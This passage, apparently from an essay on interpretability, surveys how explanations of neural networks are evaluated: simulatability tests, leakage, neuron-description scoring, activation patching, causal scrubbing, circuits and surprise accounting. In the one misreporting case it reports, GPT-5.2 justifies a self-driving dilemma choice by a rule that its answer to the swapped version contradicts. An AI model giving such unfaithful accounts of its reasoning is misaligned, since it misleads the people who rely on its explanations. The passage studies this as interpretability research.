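normalised gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

In the worked example, the explanations eliminated 0.09 / 0.38, or about 24%, of the simulators' mistakes. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%. It averaged 43% on questions about diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas.

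In roughly 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five simulators made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a self-driving car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it would avoid intervening when the numbers were equal. With the men and the women swapped, it chose to swerve, though anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would continue.

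Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run therefore cannot conclusively show whether a self-explanation is faithful. Mayne and colleagues estimated the size of this effect for two models. A simulator that always predicted Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 78%, whereas the real simulators reached 36%, so randomness accounts for about a third of the gap between the real simulators and a perfect score.

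A more serious doubt is that the explanations may have helped because they contained sensible reasoning about the question, not because they revealed something about the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The replacements worked nearly as well. The normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 family.

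In all five model families, a model's own explanations helped simulators slightly more than other models' explanations did, and Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The result supports this, but the advantage makes up only about 5–12% of the gain from explanations. Simulators could have got the rest from an explanation by a model that knew nothing about how the first one works.

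Hong and Roth (2026) found a similar pattern in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, using 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. Their simulator, GPT-5-mini, predicted the answers of three small language models. Chains of thought raised its accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while post-hoc explanations raised it by only 3 to 4. But Llama 3's chains of thought also helped it predict the other two models' answers, with an average gain of 18 points, compared with 24 for Llama 3 itself.

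One of their examples suggests why. A model had written that the passage did not mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the follow-up question was when that office was founded. The simulator needed to know almost nothing about the model to predict that it would give no answer.

Neither of these studies tested people, but Hong and Roth did in another paper, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). Twenty-eight participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up question. When they also saw GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

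Hong and Roth interpret this as evidence that explanations help people, but with 700 questions a gain of two points could easily be due to chance. The increase in confidence was much larger. Participants' comments show how confidence can rise more than accuracy. Some found a principle in the explanation that they could apply to the new question. Others had been right at first and changed their answers because of a persuasive detail that turned out not to matter.

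In the same paper, explanations helped AI simulators far more, by about 30 points for a weaker simulator and 15 for a stronger one. But on the questions that people also answered, the AI simulator made the same prediction as the participants only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An explanation that helps an AI simulator may therefore not help a person much.

The participants' results also varied with how Hong and Roth had constructed the follow-up questions. Participants gained 6 points on questions that included an extra relevant fact and lost 2 points on questions written by GPT-3.5. These two figures are uncertain because there were only 100 questions of each kind, but the AI simulators' gains also varied with the kind of question.

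### AI simulators that solve the task themselves

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers were looking for substitutes even before language models were good enough to serve as simulators. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), for example, describes algorithms that stood in for participants and compares their performance with human results, including those of Hase and Bansal. Language models can now take the test from written instructions alone, but Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) show in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that they can also do well without using the explanation.

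The study used classifiers for six collections of text. One classifier identified people's professions from their biographies, and others classified film reviews as positive or negative. In the full version of the test, a simulator received 20 texts with the classifier's outputs and an explanation, and then predicted the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts. Some explanations described concepts the classifier seemed to use. Others listed the words that mattered most, or consisted of written justifications. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the classifier was wrong on half of the texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5.

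In one condition, the simulator received no examples or explanation, only a description of the task and the names of the classes. It still scored above 0.7 on several collections. On 20 texts, 10 of which the classifier got wrong, a score of 0.7 means 14 matches. Even a simulator that matched all 10 correct outputs would have to match 4 of the 10 errors. It could do so without any information about the classifier if the texts that led the classifier to a wrong answer led the simulator to the same one.

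Adding explanations changed little. With three of the four simulators, concept-based explanations generally raised the score by one to three points, and written justifications did not reliably improve it. The fourth simulator, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with most kinds of explanation.

Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators were mostly classifying the texts on their own rather than predicting the classifier's output. A simulator's predictions under different conditions, with or without explanations, agreed on 77–90% of the texts. On IMDB film reviews, simulators nearly always gave the correct label, so they matched the classifier only about half the time. Instructing a simulator to reproduce the classifier's output even where its own label would differ generally lowered the score.

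The quality of an explanation also seemed to matter little. For a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method produced a concept for dentists that included the words "dentistry" and "teeth". Another method's concept included "scholarship" and "professor" and was marked as evidence against the class. The two methods had identical average scores on this set.

In Poché and colleagues' experiments, explanations helped the simulators most clearly on a task with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Without explanations, the simulators did worse on this task than on others, which left more room for improvement.

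An obvious remedy is to hide the class names, but Poché and colleagues show that an explanation can undo this by revealing them. In the anonymised test, "surgeon" might become "Class_0", and the simulator has to learn from the examples and explanations which texts belong to which class. They constructed an explanation that only matched each anonymous class to its original name and contained no information about how the classifier works. It still beat every real explanation method, scoring on average about 2 points higher than the best of them and 14 points higher than no explanation.

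This kind of leak is harder to prevent than one in which the explanation states the output. Keeping the explained texts separate from the test texts does not help, because the leak works on any text. Replacing the class names in the explanations would not be enough either, since a synonym or a list of typical words could reveal them.

Poché and colleagues recommend that researchers who use AI simulators:

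- include a large share of the classifier's errors, so that the test emphasises behaviour specific to that classifier;
- add a baseline explanation that only leaks the labels, and check that real explanations beat it;
- use several simulators, report the results for each, and prefer more capable ones;
- repeat the test often enough for stable estimates, and report the size of the gains as well as their statistical significance;
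- choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator cannot easily solve from what it already knows.

Their simulators were small models, with at most 15 billion weights, and did not reason before answering. Stronger simulators may be better at imitating another model when told to, but they are also better at solving the task, so the problem may persist as simulators improve.

### Predicting the activity of a single neuron

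Researchers have applied the same idea to individual neurons and features. The explanation is a short description of what makes a neuron active, and the simulator predicts the neuron's activity instead of the model's answer. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method at OpenAI. GPT-4 read passages in which a neuron of the older model GPT-2 had been active and wrote a description. It then used the description to predict how active the neuron would be at each word or word piece of a passage.

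The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. It is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in proportion, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a neuron's activity on the words "from Paris to Rome" is 0, 8, 0, 0. The description "the word Paris" might lead to the prediction 0, 6, 0, 0, which has a correlation of 1 because scale does not matter. The description "capital cities" might lead to 0, 6, 0, 6, for a correlation of about 0.58.

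In its announcement of the work, OpenAI said that it was releasing descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 and that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) later replaced word-by-word prediction with simpler questions that take less computation. In a detection test, an AI scorer reads a passage and judges whether it contains anything that fits the description. In a fuzzing test, some words are marked and the scorer judges whether those words fit.

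The research group EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) likewise estimates that costs fell about 150-fold. Researchers can therefore now score far more descriptions than anyone could check by hand, so they depend heavily on the scores being meaningful.

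Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined whether a scorer can do well without the description. In fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that collects descriptions of features, passages where the feature was inactive averaged 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 where it was active. A rule that only counted marks, built with advance knowledge of how many the inactive passages carried, was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage. The AI scorers, which had read the descriptions, were right 83.8% of the time. A similar rule without that advance knowledge scored 90.2% on features that Chen had set aside for a final check, against 84.4% for the AI scorers.

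The data from OpenAI had a comparable weakness. On a sample of 400 neurons, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.16 with the real activity. The data files listed the five passages with the strongest activity first, and a rule that predicted activity throughout those five and none elsewhere had a correlation of 0.23. GPT-4 did not see the passages in this order, so it could not have used this rule, but the comparison shows that a correlation of 0.16 is little evidence of a description's quality.

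Chen did find that some scorers use the descriptions. When he gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, but the accuracy of the one original AI scorer he could still run hardly changed. He also tested a commercial scorer called Jev on passages cut at random positions, so that it could not use the position of the strongest activity as a clue. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real activity when it received the right description, and 0.01 when it received the description of a different feature. Chen adds that his results show that the level of a score may mean little, but not that published rankings of methods are wrong.

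A good score has limited meaning because Heap, Lawson and colleagues obtained similar scores from random networks. It also doesn't show what the rest of the network does with the activity, which researchers can find out only by intervening.

### What a sound test needs

A sound test of simulatability needs a baseline group that doesn't see the explanation. Otherwise, both groups should have the same materials, including the examples, and the same time to study them. Comparing the real explanation with an irrelevant one is a stricter test. Colin and colleagues used heat maps unrelated to the model, and Chen used descriptions of the wrong features. If an irrelevant explanation helps as much as the real one, the benefit may come from closer attention or a hint about the task.

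The test also needs enough cases where the model errs. Suppose a model is right on 95% of inputs. A simulator who knows the subject and always gives the right answer will predict 95% of the model's outputs, so an explanation can add at most 5 percentage points. If the model errs on half of the test inputs, the same simulator scores 50%. However, accuracy on such a set is a poor estimate of accuracy in ordinary use, where errors are rarer. Researchers can avoid confusion by reporting the simulator's accuracy separately for the model's correct and incorrect outputs.

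Finally, the test needs a control for leakage, which occurs when an explanation gives away the model's output. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a score that measures how much explanations help a simulator predict the output while controlling for leakage. A simple check is to show the simulator an explanation without its input. If the simulator can still name the output, the explanation leaks.

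In the worked example, the explanations led to 18 more correct predictions on 200 inputs, a gain of 9 percentage points. Suppose this check finds leaks in 60 of the explanations, and 16 of the 18 extra correct predictions came from those 60 inputs. The gain on the other 140 inputs is then two predictions, or 1.4 percentage points.

This check would not detect the leak in Poché and colleagues' anonymised test, because a simulator who learns that Class_0 means "surgeon" still has to read each biography. In that test, an explanation needs to improve predictions more than one that reveals only the class names.

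## Understanding as predicting what happens when parts of the model are changed

A look-up table such as Ben's gets a perfect simulatability score whichever strings the tester chooses. Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore think that predicting outputs is too weak a criterion. In their view, someone who understands a model can also predict what it will do after a deliberate change to its internal parts. Cara made such a prediction for the toy network when the both-zeros unit failed.

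The philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation supports this demand. On this account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes it, a causal explanation answers questions of the form "what if things had been different?" Hooke's law, for example, explains how hard a spring pulls back when someone stretches it a certain distance, because the law also gives the right force for other distances, until the spring breaks. An intervention, in Woodward's sense, changes one factor and affects the outcome only through that factor.

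On this account, an explanation is deeper if it answers more such questions about the same outcome. Galileo's law gives the speed of a body falling near the ground. Newton's law of gravitation also implies how that speed would differ if the Earth were heavier or the body much higher up. Cara's explanation is deeper than Ben's table because it also covers damaged units.

By this measure, more detail always seems better. Someone with the full list of a network's weights can answer every question about every possible change by making the change on a computer and running the result. The philosophers Franklin-Hall and Weslake object that, for this reason, Woodward's account always ranks the most detailed explanation highest. But more detail can also explain less. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each carcinogen in tobacco smoke accounts for only some cases of lung cancer,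 whereas smoking makes a difference to most of them. A criterion for neural networks based on Woodward's idea therefore has to require that the predictions come from something simpler than the weights.

Neural networks suit this criterion unusually well. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, points out that researchers can observe every unit at once and alter any unit or connection, which neuroscientists cannot do even with a tiny worm. Researchers can also repeat a run with only one thing changed. Lindsay recommends that they use an analysis to form a hypothesis, then devise an experiment that tests it directly. Because they can record the whole network, they cannot attribute a failed prediction to a part they didn't record.

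### Removing and replacing activity

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a part's contribution and leaves the rest of the network running. In zero ablation, researchers set the part's activity to 0, which is what the damage did to the both-zeros unit. This can mislead them when later parts rely on the usual level of activity. Suppose a unit's activity is always 5 and the next unit subtracts 5. The first unit carries no information about the input, but setting it to 0 would still change the output.

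Mean ablation avoids this by replacing the activity with its average over a set of inputs. The both-zeros unit's activity is 1 on 64 of the 256 strings and 0 on the others, so its average is 0.25. With the activity fixed at 0.25, the network answers "no" to every string that begins and ends in 0, as it did after the damage.

The result of mean ablation depends on which inputs are used to compute the mean. If a researcher averages the unit's activation only over strings that begin and end in 0, the mean is 1. Mean ablation then changes nothing on those strings, and she may wrongly conclude that the unit plays no part in the computation.

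Activation patching copies a part's activity from one run into another. On 11101000, both units are at 0 and the toy network answers "no". On 01101000, the both-zeros unit is at 1. If a researcher copies that 1 into the run on 11101000, the network answers "yes", even though the string's first and last bits differ. Cara can predict this too. The result is also better evidence of what the unit's activity means, because the copied 1 makes the network respond as though the string began and ended in 0.

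### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Patching can also test whether a network follows a particular sequence of steps. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. A researcher suspects that the network adds the first two, stores their sum in a certain part, and then adds the third.

For the input 1, 3, 5, this algorithm stores 4 and outputs 9. For 4, 5, 6, it stores 9 and outputs 15. If we replace the stored 4 in the first calculation with the stored 9 from the second, the algorithm outputs 9 + 5 = 14. The researcher makes the same swap in the network, copying the activity of the suspected part from the run on 4, 5, 6 into the run on 1, 3, 5. An output of 14 supports her hypothesis.

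A network that added the last two numbers first would give the same answers in ordinary use. But the part storing its intermediate sum would hold 8 in one run and 11 in the other, so replacing the 8 with the 11 would produce 1 + 11 = 12.

If the network and the algorithm agree on every such swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that the causes and effects among its few steps correctly summarise those among the network's many parts. Researchers can report the share of swaps on which the two agree. Stanford AI Lab notes that this share can be below 100% even when the network makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea into a formal theory, intended as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The causal abstraction standard answers the worry about unlimited detail, because an explanation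 much simpler than the weights can meet it.

A failed swap is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the researcher may have the right algorithm but have swapped the wrong part. She has to guess which part stores the sum, and in a large network the number of candidates, including groups of parts, is enormous.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test a whole explanation at once. The explanation has to state which steps the network carries out and which part carries out each step. It thereby implies that many replacements should make no difference, and the test makes as many of them as possible:

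1. Choose an input at random.
2. For each part that the explanation mentions, replace its activity with its activity on another random input for which that step has the same result.
3. For everything else, use the activity from any random input.
4. Record the output, repeat this many times, and measure how much of the network's performance is left.

Cara's explanation passes the test perfectly. When the input is 01101000, the test might replace the both-zeros unit's activity with its activity on 00010110, which also begins and ends in 0. It might replace the both-ones unit's activity with its activity on 10000010, which also doesn't have a 1 at both ends. The network still answers "yes", and its answer also stays the same for every other string and every permitted replacement.

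Suppose Ann's explanation is that the sum of the two activities shows whether the string is a palindrome. Since 01101000 is not a palindrome, the test may replace its sum with the sum from any other non-palindrome. Of the 240 non-palindromes, only 112 have matching end bits, so the network now answers "no" more often than "yes". Over all strings, it keeps its original answer about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the replacements were completely random. If completely random replacement counts as 0% and the intact network as 100%, Ann's explanation recovers about 7% of the performance.

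Redwood Research tried the method on a small network that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. Two partly detailed versions of the explanation recovered 88% and 84% of the network's performance, and a version that combined their details recovered 72%. The researchers also studied how a two-layer language model continues repeated patterns, such as predicting B after A when "A B" has occurred earlier in the text. The standard account of this behaviour recovered only 35%. Several corrections, which let information flow along more routes, raised this to 86%.

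A vaguer explanation can score higher because it permits fewer replacements, as the parentheses results illustrate. An explanation consisting only of the claim that the whole network matters would score 100%. We therefore need to know how specific an explanation is before we can interpret its score.

Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. If a researcher left out every string that has matching end bits but isn't a palindrome, Ann's explanation would score 100%.

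### Three demands on a circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the best-known early circuit in a language model in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct last word is "Mary", the name that occurs only once.

GPT-2 is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. It has 144 attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that accounts for most of GPT-2's ability to complete the sentence with "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use this signal to steer a third group, the name movers, away from "John", and the name movers then copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence.

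To test the circuit, they measured how much higher the model scored the correct name than the wrong one. F(M) is the average difference for the whole model M, and F(C) is the average difference after mean ablation removes every head outside the circuit C. They required the circuit to meet three criteria.

Faithfulness, in the narrow sense used here, requires the circuit's score, F(C), to be close to the model's, F(M). The model's average score was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

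Completeness requires the circuit to contain everything that the model uses for the task. A faithful circuit can fail this demand if the model has spare parts. Suppose the toy network had a second both-zeros unit, identical to the first. A circuit with only one of the two would still answer every string correctly. But if that unit failed, Cara would predict 64 changed answers, and none would change, because the spare would do the job. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the model, and compared what was left:

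incompleteness for K = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

The difference should be small for every K. It was small when a random K or a whole group of heads with the same role was removed, but a search for the worst case found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original preference.

Minimality requires every part of the circuit to matter. A part meets this requirement if removing it has a clear effect after some other set of parts has been taken out. Testing each part only on its own would miss backup parts, which make no difference until the parts they replace are gone. In the GPT-2 circuit, removing any head changed the preference by at least 1% of its original size in some such test.

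When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers from GPT-2, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. A smaller circuit without the backups came within 0.1 of the model's performance, so it was at least as faithful as the full circuit, but removing random sets of heads showed that it was much less complete.

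Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. Since the model detects the repeated name, a sentence that repeats both names should cause errors. With "Mary had a good day" inserted in the middle, the model assigned the wrong name a higher probability in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. This is a successful prediction on new inputs, though they admit that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit.

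All these results depend on the sentences used. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports on circuits that an automated method found in GPT-2 for variants of the same task. A circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. Even on a fixed set of sentences, more than one circuit may meet the demands.

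### Sparse circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers to be easier to explain. They trained the models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit therefore had only a few connections for a researcher to trace.

They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched automatically for the smallest circuit that still performed well. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models of similar overall ability. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects the opening mark, another identifies whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to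 the place where the text closes.

Gao and colleagues' test was stricter than the one for the GPT-2 circuit. Wang and colleagues had taken their averages over sentences built from the same templates, so the heads outside the circuit could still supply whatever those sentences had in common, such as their grammar. Gao and colleagues took averages over the whole range of the training data, which removes that shared information. They also explained the model in terms of single units and connections, whereas the GPT-2 circuit was made of attention heads, which have 64 channels each. When they removed only the circuit, performance collapsed, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

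They avoided activation patching for this purpose because it can miss parts of a circuit. In one task, the model had to remember whether a variable was a set or a piece of text. The two inputs in each pair used the same variable name, so patching between them could not reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name.

The best evidence that Gao and colleagues understood a circuit came from one that counts how deeply a list is nested in brackets. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers inferred that a very long list would dilute this average, so the model would close a nested list with too few brackets. The intact model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made the model use too many. Understanding the circuit thus let the researchers correctly predict how unmodified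 models, including some they had not analyzed, would respond to ordinary inputs.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

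### When every explanation fails

The sparse circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing. Activations that should be interchangeable sometimes aren't, and in early experiments the circuits performed much worse when activations were replaced with random ones than with averages. Gao and colleagues argue their weaker test is still informative, because an unusual average should harm performance much more often than it helps. But they think full confidence in a circuit will require some form of causal scrubbing.

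Leo Gao writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest metrics researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones. This need not conflict with Redwood Research's figures of 72% and 86%, which came from single behaviours in very small models. Gao thinks the field should move to stronger metrics step by step, but he sees a problem with incentives, because a paper that uses a stricter test may look no more impressive than earlier ones.

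Buck Shlegeris, who worked on causal scrubbing at Redwood Research, drew the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. In a later review, he called causal scrubbing the most reasonable available measure of how much an explanation explains. He also wrote that its main contribution was negative and that it helped convince his team to give up interpretability research. He doubts that anyone has ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. Another researcher replied that explanations of tiny networks that do modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

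Shlegeris and Gao agree about the results but disagree about the prospects. A score of zero at least shows that the criterion has content, because an explanation can fail it. But if two explanations both score zero, researchers can't tell from this test which is better, so for now they need the weaker tests to measure progress.

### Removing transistors from a chip

Interventions can also succeed without leading to understanding. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers designed this chip and know exactly how it works, so Jonas and Kording could check the results against its known design.

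In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording removed each of the 3,510 transistors in a simulated MOS 6502 chip in turn and checked whether the chip could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the chip contains a "Donkey Kong transistor".

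Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". No transistor is specialised for Donkey Kong. The transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, which any program may use, and only one game happened to need a particular circuit. The experiment was sound and its results were repeatable, but the researchers had sorted them by game, which isn't how the chip is organised.

An engineer would instead explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and may then send two stored numbers to a unit that adds them. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish what a cash register does (addition), the procedure it uses (for example, adding digits and carrying), and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Removing parts bears most directly on the last of these, and the results are hard to interpret without some idea of the other two. Jonas and Kording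 think their experiment would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one sum. But a researcher would need to suspect that the chip adds before choosing that operation.

The chip also shows that a look-up table can pass a test based on interventions. Imagine that Ben has a table of what happens to each game when each transistor is removed. With 10,530 entries, he can correctly predict every result of Jonas and Kording's experiment without knowing that the chip can add. He couldn't predict the results for a fourth game, or for the removal of two transistors at once unless he extended his table to cover about 6.2 million pairs. An engineer who knows where the adder is and how it works could make predictions about all of these cases from the same short description.

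## Understanding as a short account that gives accurate estimates

A table such as Ben's can predict the results of the transistor experiment as well as an engineer's short description of the chip can. Some researchers therefore require an explanation to both predict and save effort. On this view, someone who understands a model has an account of it that is much shorter than a list of everything it does and still gives accurate estimates of its behaviour.

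### Description length

Information theory offers a way to measure the saving. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so the length of a description in bits is the number of such answers needed to write it down. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, recommends the account M of some data D that minimises

L(M) + L(D|M)

L(M) is the length of the account. L(D|M) is the length of the extra information someone with the account needs to recover the data exactly. A very simple account leaves many corrections to record, and a very elaborate one may add more length than it saves in corrections.

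The data are the toy network's 256 answers. Ben's table uses one bit per string, so it takes 256 bits, and it needs no corrections. To state her rule, Cara has to name two of the eight positions, which takes about 5 bits because there are 28 possible pairs, and say whether "yes" means they match or differ, which takes one more. Her total is about 6 bits. Ann's rule about palindromes is short too, but the network also answers "yes" to many strings that are not palindromes, and specifying which ones takes about 235 bits. Her rule and its corrections together are only slightly shorter than Ben's table.

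The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld argued in 2019 that understanding is a matter of compression. He holds that people understand something if they have a compact representation of it from which they can generate the information they need. His account gives a reason to say that Cara understands the network better than Ben even while all its units are working. The philosophers Matthieu Queloz and Pierre Beckmann deny that understanding is the same as compression, but even if they are right, a measure of compression could still be good evidence of understanding.

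The formula doesn't describe how a network works when it is applied to outputs alone. A second network that reached the same 256 answers by a different method would have the same six-bit description. Researchers who want to explain how a network works internally have therefore applied the same trade-off to reasoning that starts from the weights.

### Short proofs of a model's accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal, Chan and colleagues (2024) turned explanations into mathematical proofs. They trained a small transformer to pick out the largest of several numbers, then proved lower bounds on its accuracy in several ways. They compared the proofs by length, meaning how much computation each one takes, and by how close its bound came to the true accuracy.

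The toy network shows how the two measures trade off. Suppose we want to prove that it correctly computes whether the end bits match.

| What the proof uses | Cases to check | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% |
| The both-ones unit only | 1 | 25% |
| Both units, and the zero weights on the middle bits | 4 | 100% |
| Every string in turn | 256 | 100% |

The second row covers only the case where both end bits are 1. The both-ones unit is then at 1, the other unit can't be negative, and the sum exceeds one half, so the network is right on at least those 64 strings. The third row is Cara's explanation, in which four combinations of end bits cover all 256 strings once she has confirmed that the weights on the middle bits are zero. The last row requires no understanding of the network.

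The reduction in work grows quickly with the size of the problem. If a network compares four numbers with 64 possible values each, checking every input takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, checks. A proof whose length grew only with the cube of the number of possible values would take about 262,000 steps.

Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that knowing more about the mechanism makes shorter proofs possible. They also found that they could grade an interpretation's faithfulness by how tight a bound it gave. Under *Causal Scrubbing*, a vague explanation could get a high score. If explanations are compared by their proofs instead, the claim that the whole network matters gives only the brute-force proof, which is tight but as long as a proof can usefully be. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that researchers can apply the test to causal explanations from any source by building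 each explanation into a program that takes the network's weights and returns a guaranteed accuracy.

The evidence comes from a one-layer network on a toy task, and Gross and colleagues say their proofs taught them nothing qualitatively new about the network. They also met an obstacle they call compounding structureless errors. An explanation always ignores some small effects, and a proof has to allow for the worst combined error those effects could cause.

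Because of this obstacle, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that supported the work, thinks proofs about large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC argues in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that a proof must account for every way in which parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. For instance, one unit in an image classifier may detect curves and pass the signal to a later unit. To guarantee anything about the later unit, a proof has to rule out a third unit that cancels the signal. Researchers normally assume that no such unit exists until someone finds one.

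This strictness can force a proof to allow for much more error than is likely. Suppose an explanation ignores 1,000 small effects, each of which shifts the output up or down by 0.01. In the worst case, they all point the same way and shift it by 10. If their directions are unrelated, the total shift is typically about 0.01 × √1,000, or 0.3. A proof has to allow for a shift of 10 unless it can establish that the directions are unrelated, and the absence of a pattern is notoriously hard to prove.

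ARC proposes instead to assume that there is no pattern until someone points one out, and to make the best guess on that basis. For example, treating the digits of π as random gives the estimate that a tenth of them are zeros. ARC produced an estimate of this kind for the same transformer, and it was much closer to the true accuracy than the figures that the proofs guaranteed. But the estimate guarantees nothing, and it has to change if someone later finds a unit that cancels the signal.

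### Surprise accounting

Without a proof, there is no guaranteed figure to assess, so ARC needed another way to grade explanations. Its method, surprise accounting, measures how surprising a network's behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of an event with probability *p* is log₂(1/*p*) bits. A fair coin landing heads has 1 bit of surprise, and an event with a 1 in 1,024 chance has 10. The first term counts how often the explanation depends on something that "just worked out". The second counts the surprise that remains after the explanation. The sum resembles the formula for description length, and ARC also likens it to the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to penalise models with many adjustable parameters.

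ARC's worked example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The eight inputs feed both the top and bottom halves of the circuit, and a final gate combines the two results. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs. ARC compares four explanations of this.

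| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates do too | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs was equally likely to give TRUE or FALSE, so each TRUE carries 1 bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits.

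The last gate is an OR. It could as easily have been an AND, so specifying which it is takes 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, which lowers the surprise of each TRUE from 1 bit to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. Over 256 inputs, the total surprise is 106.25 bits.

Next, we can compare each place where a NOT gate could occur in the top half with the corresponding place in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one place in each pair has a NOT gate. In later layers, either both have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, so specifying this pattern takes 15 more bits. The pattern makes the two halves tend to differ. They start out exactly opposite, and each further layer of gates halves their correlation, from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125, because we still treat the AND and OR gates as random. Two inputs that tend to differ are less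 likely to both be FALSE, so the chance that the last gate outputs TRUE rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, which take 7 bits to describe. By De Morgan's laws, swapping AND with OR and reversing the inputs reverses the output, so the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half. One of the two must be TRUE, and the last gate needs only one TRUE input, so the circuit always outputs TRUE and its outputs are no longer surprising.

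The third row of the table shows that the total can be a misleading guide during research. The pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits and removes 15.08, so on its own it looks worthless. A researcher who kept only discoveries that clearly lowered the total right away might have dropped it, yet the full explanation depends on it.

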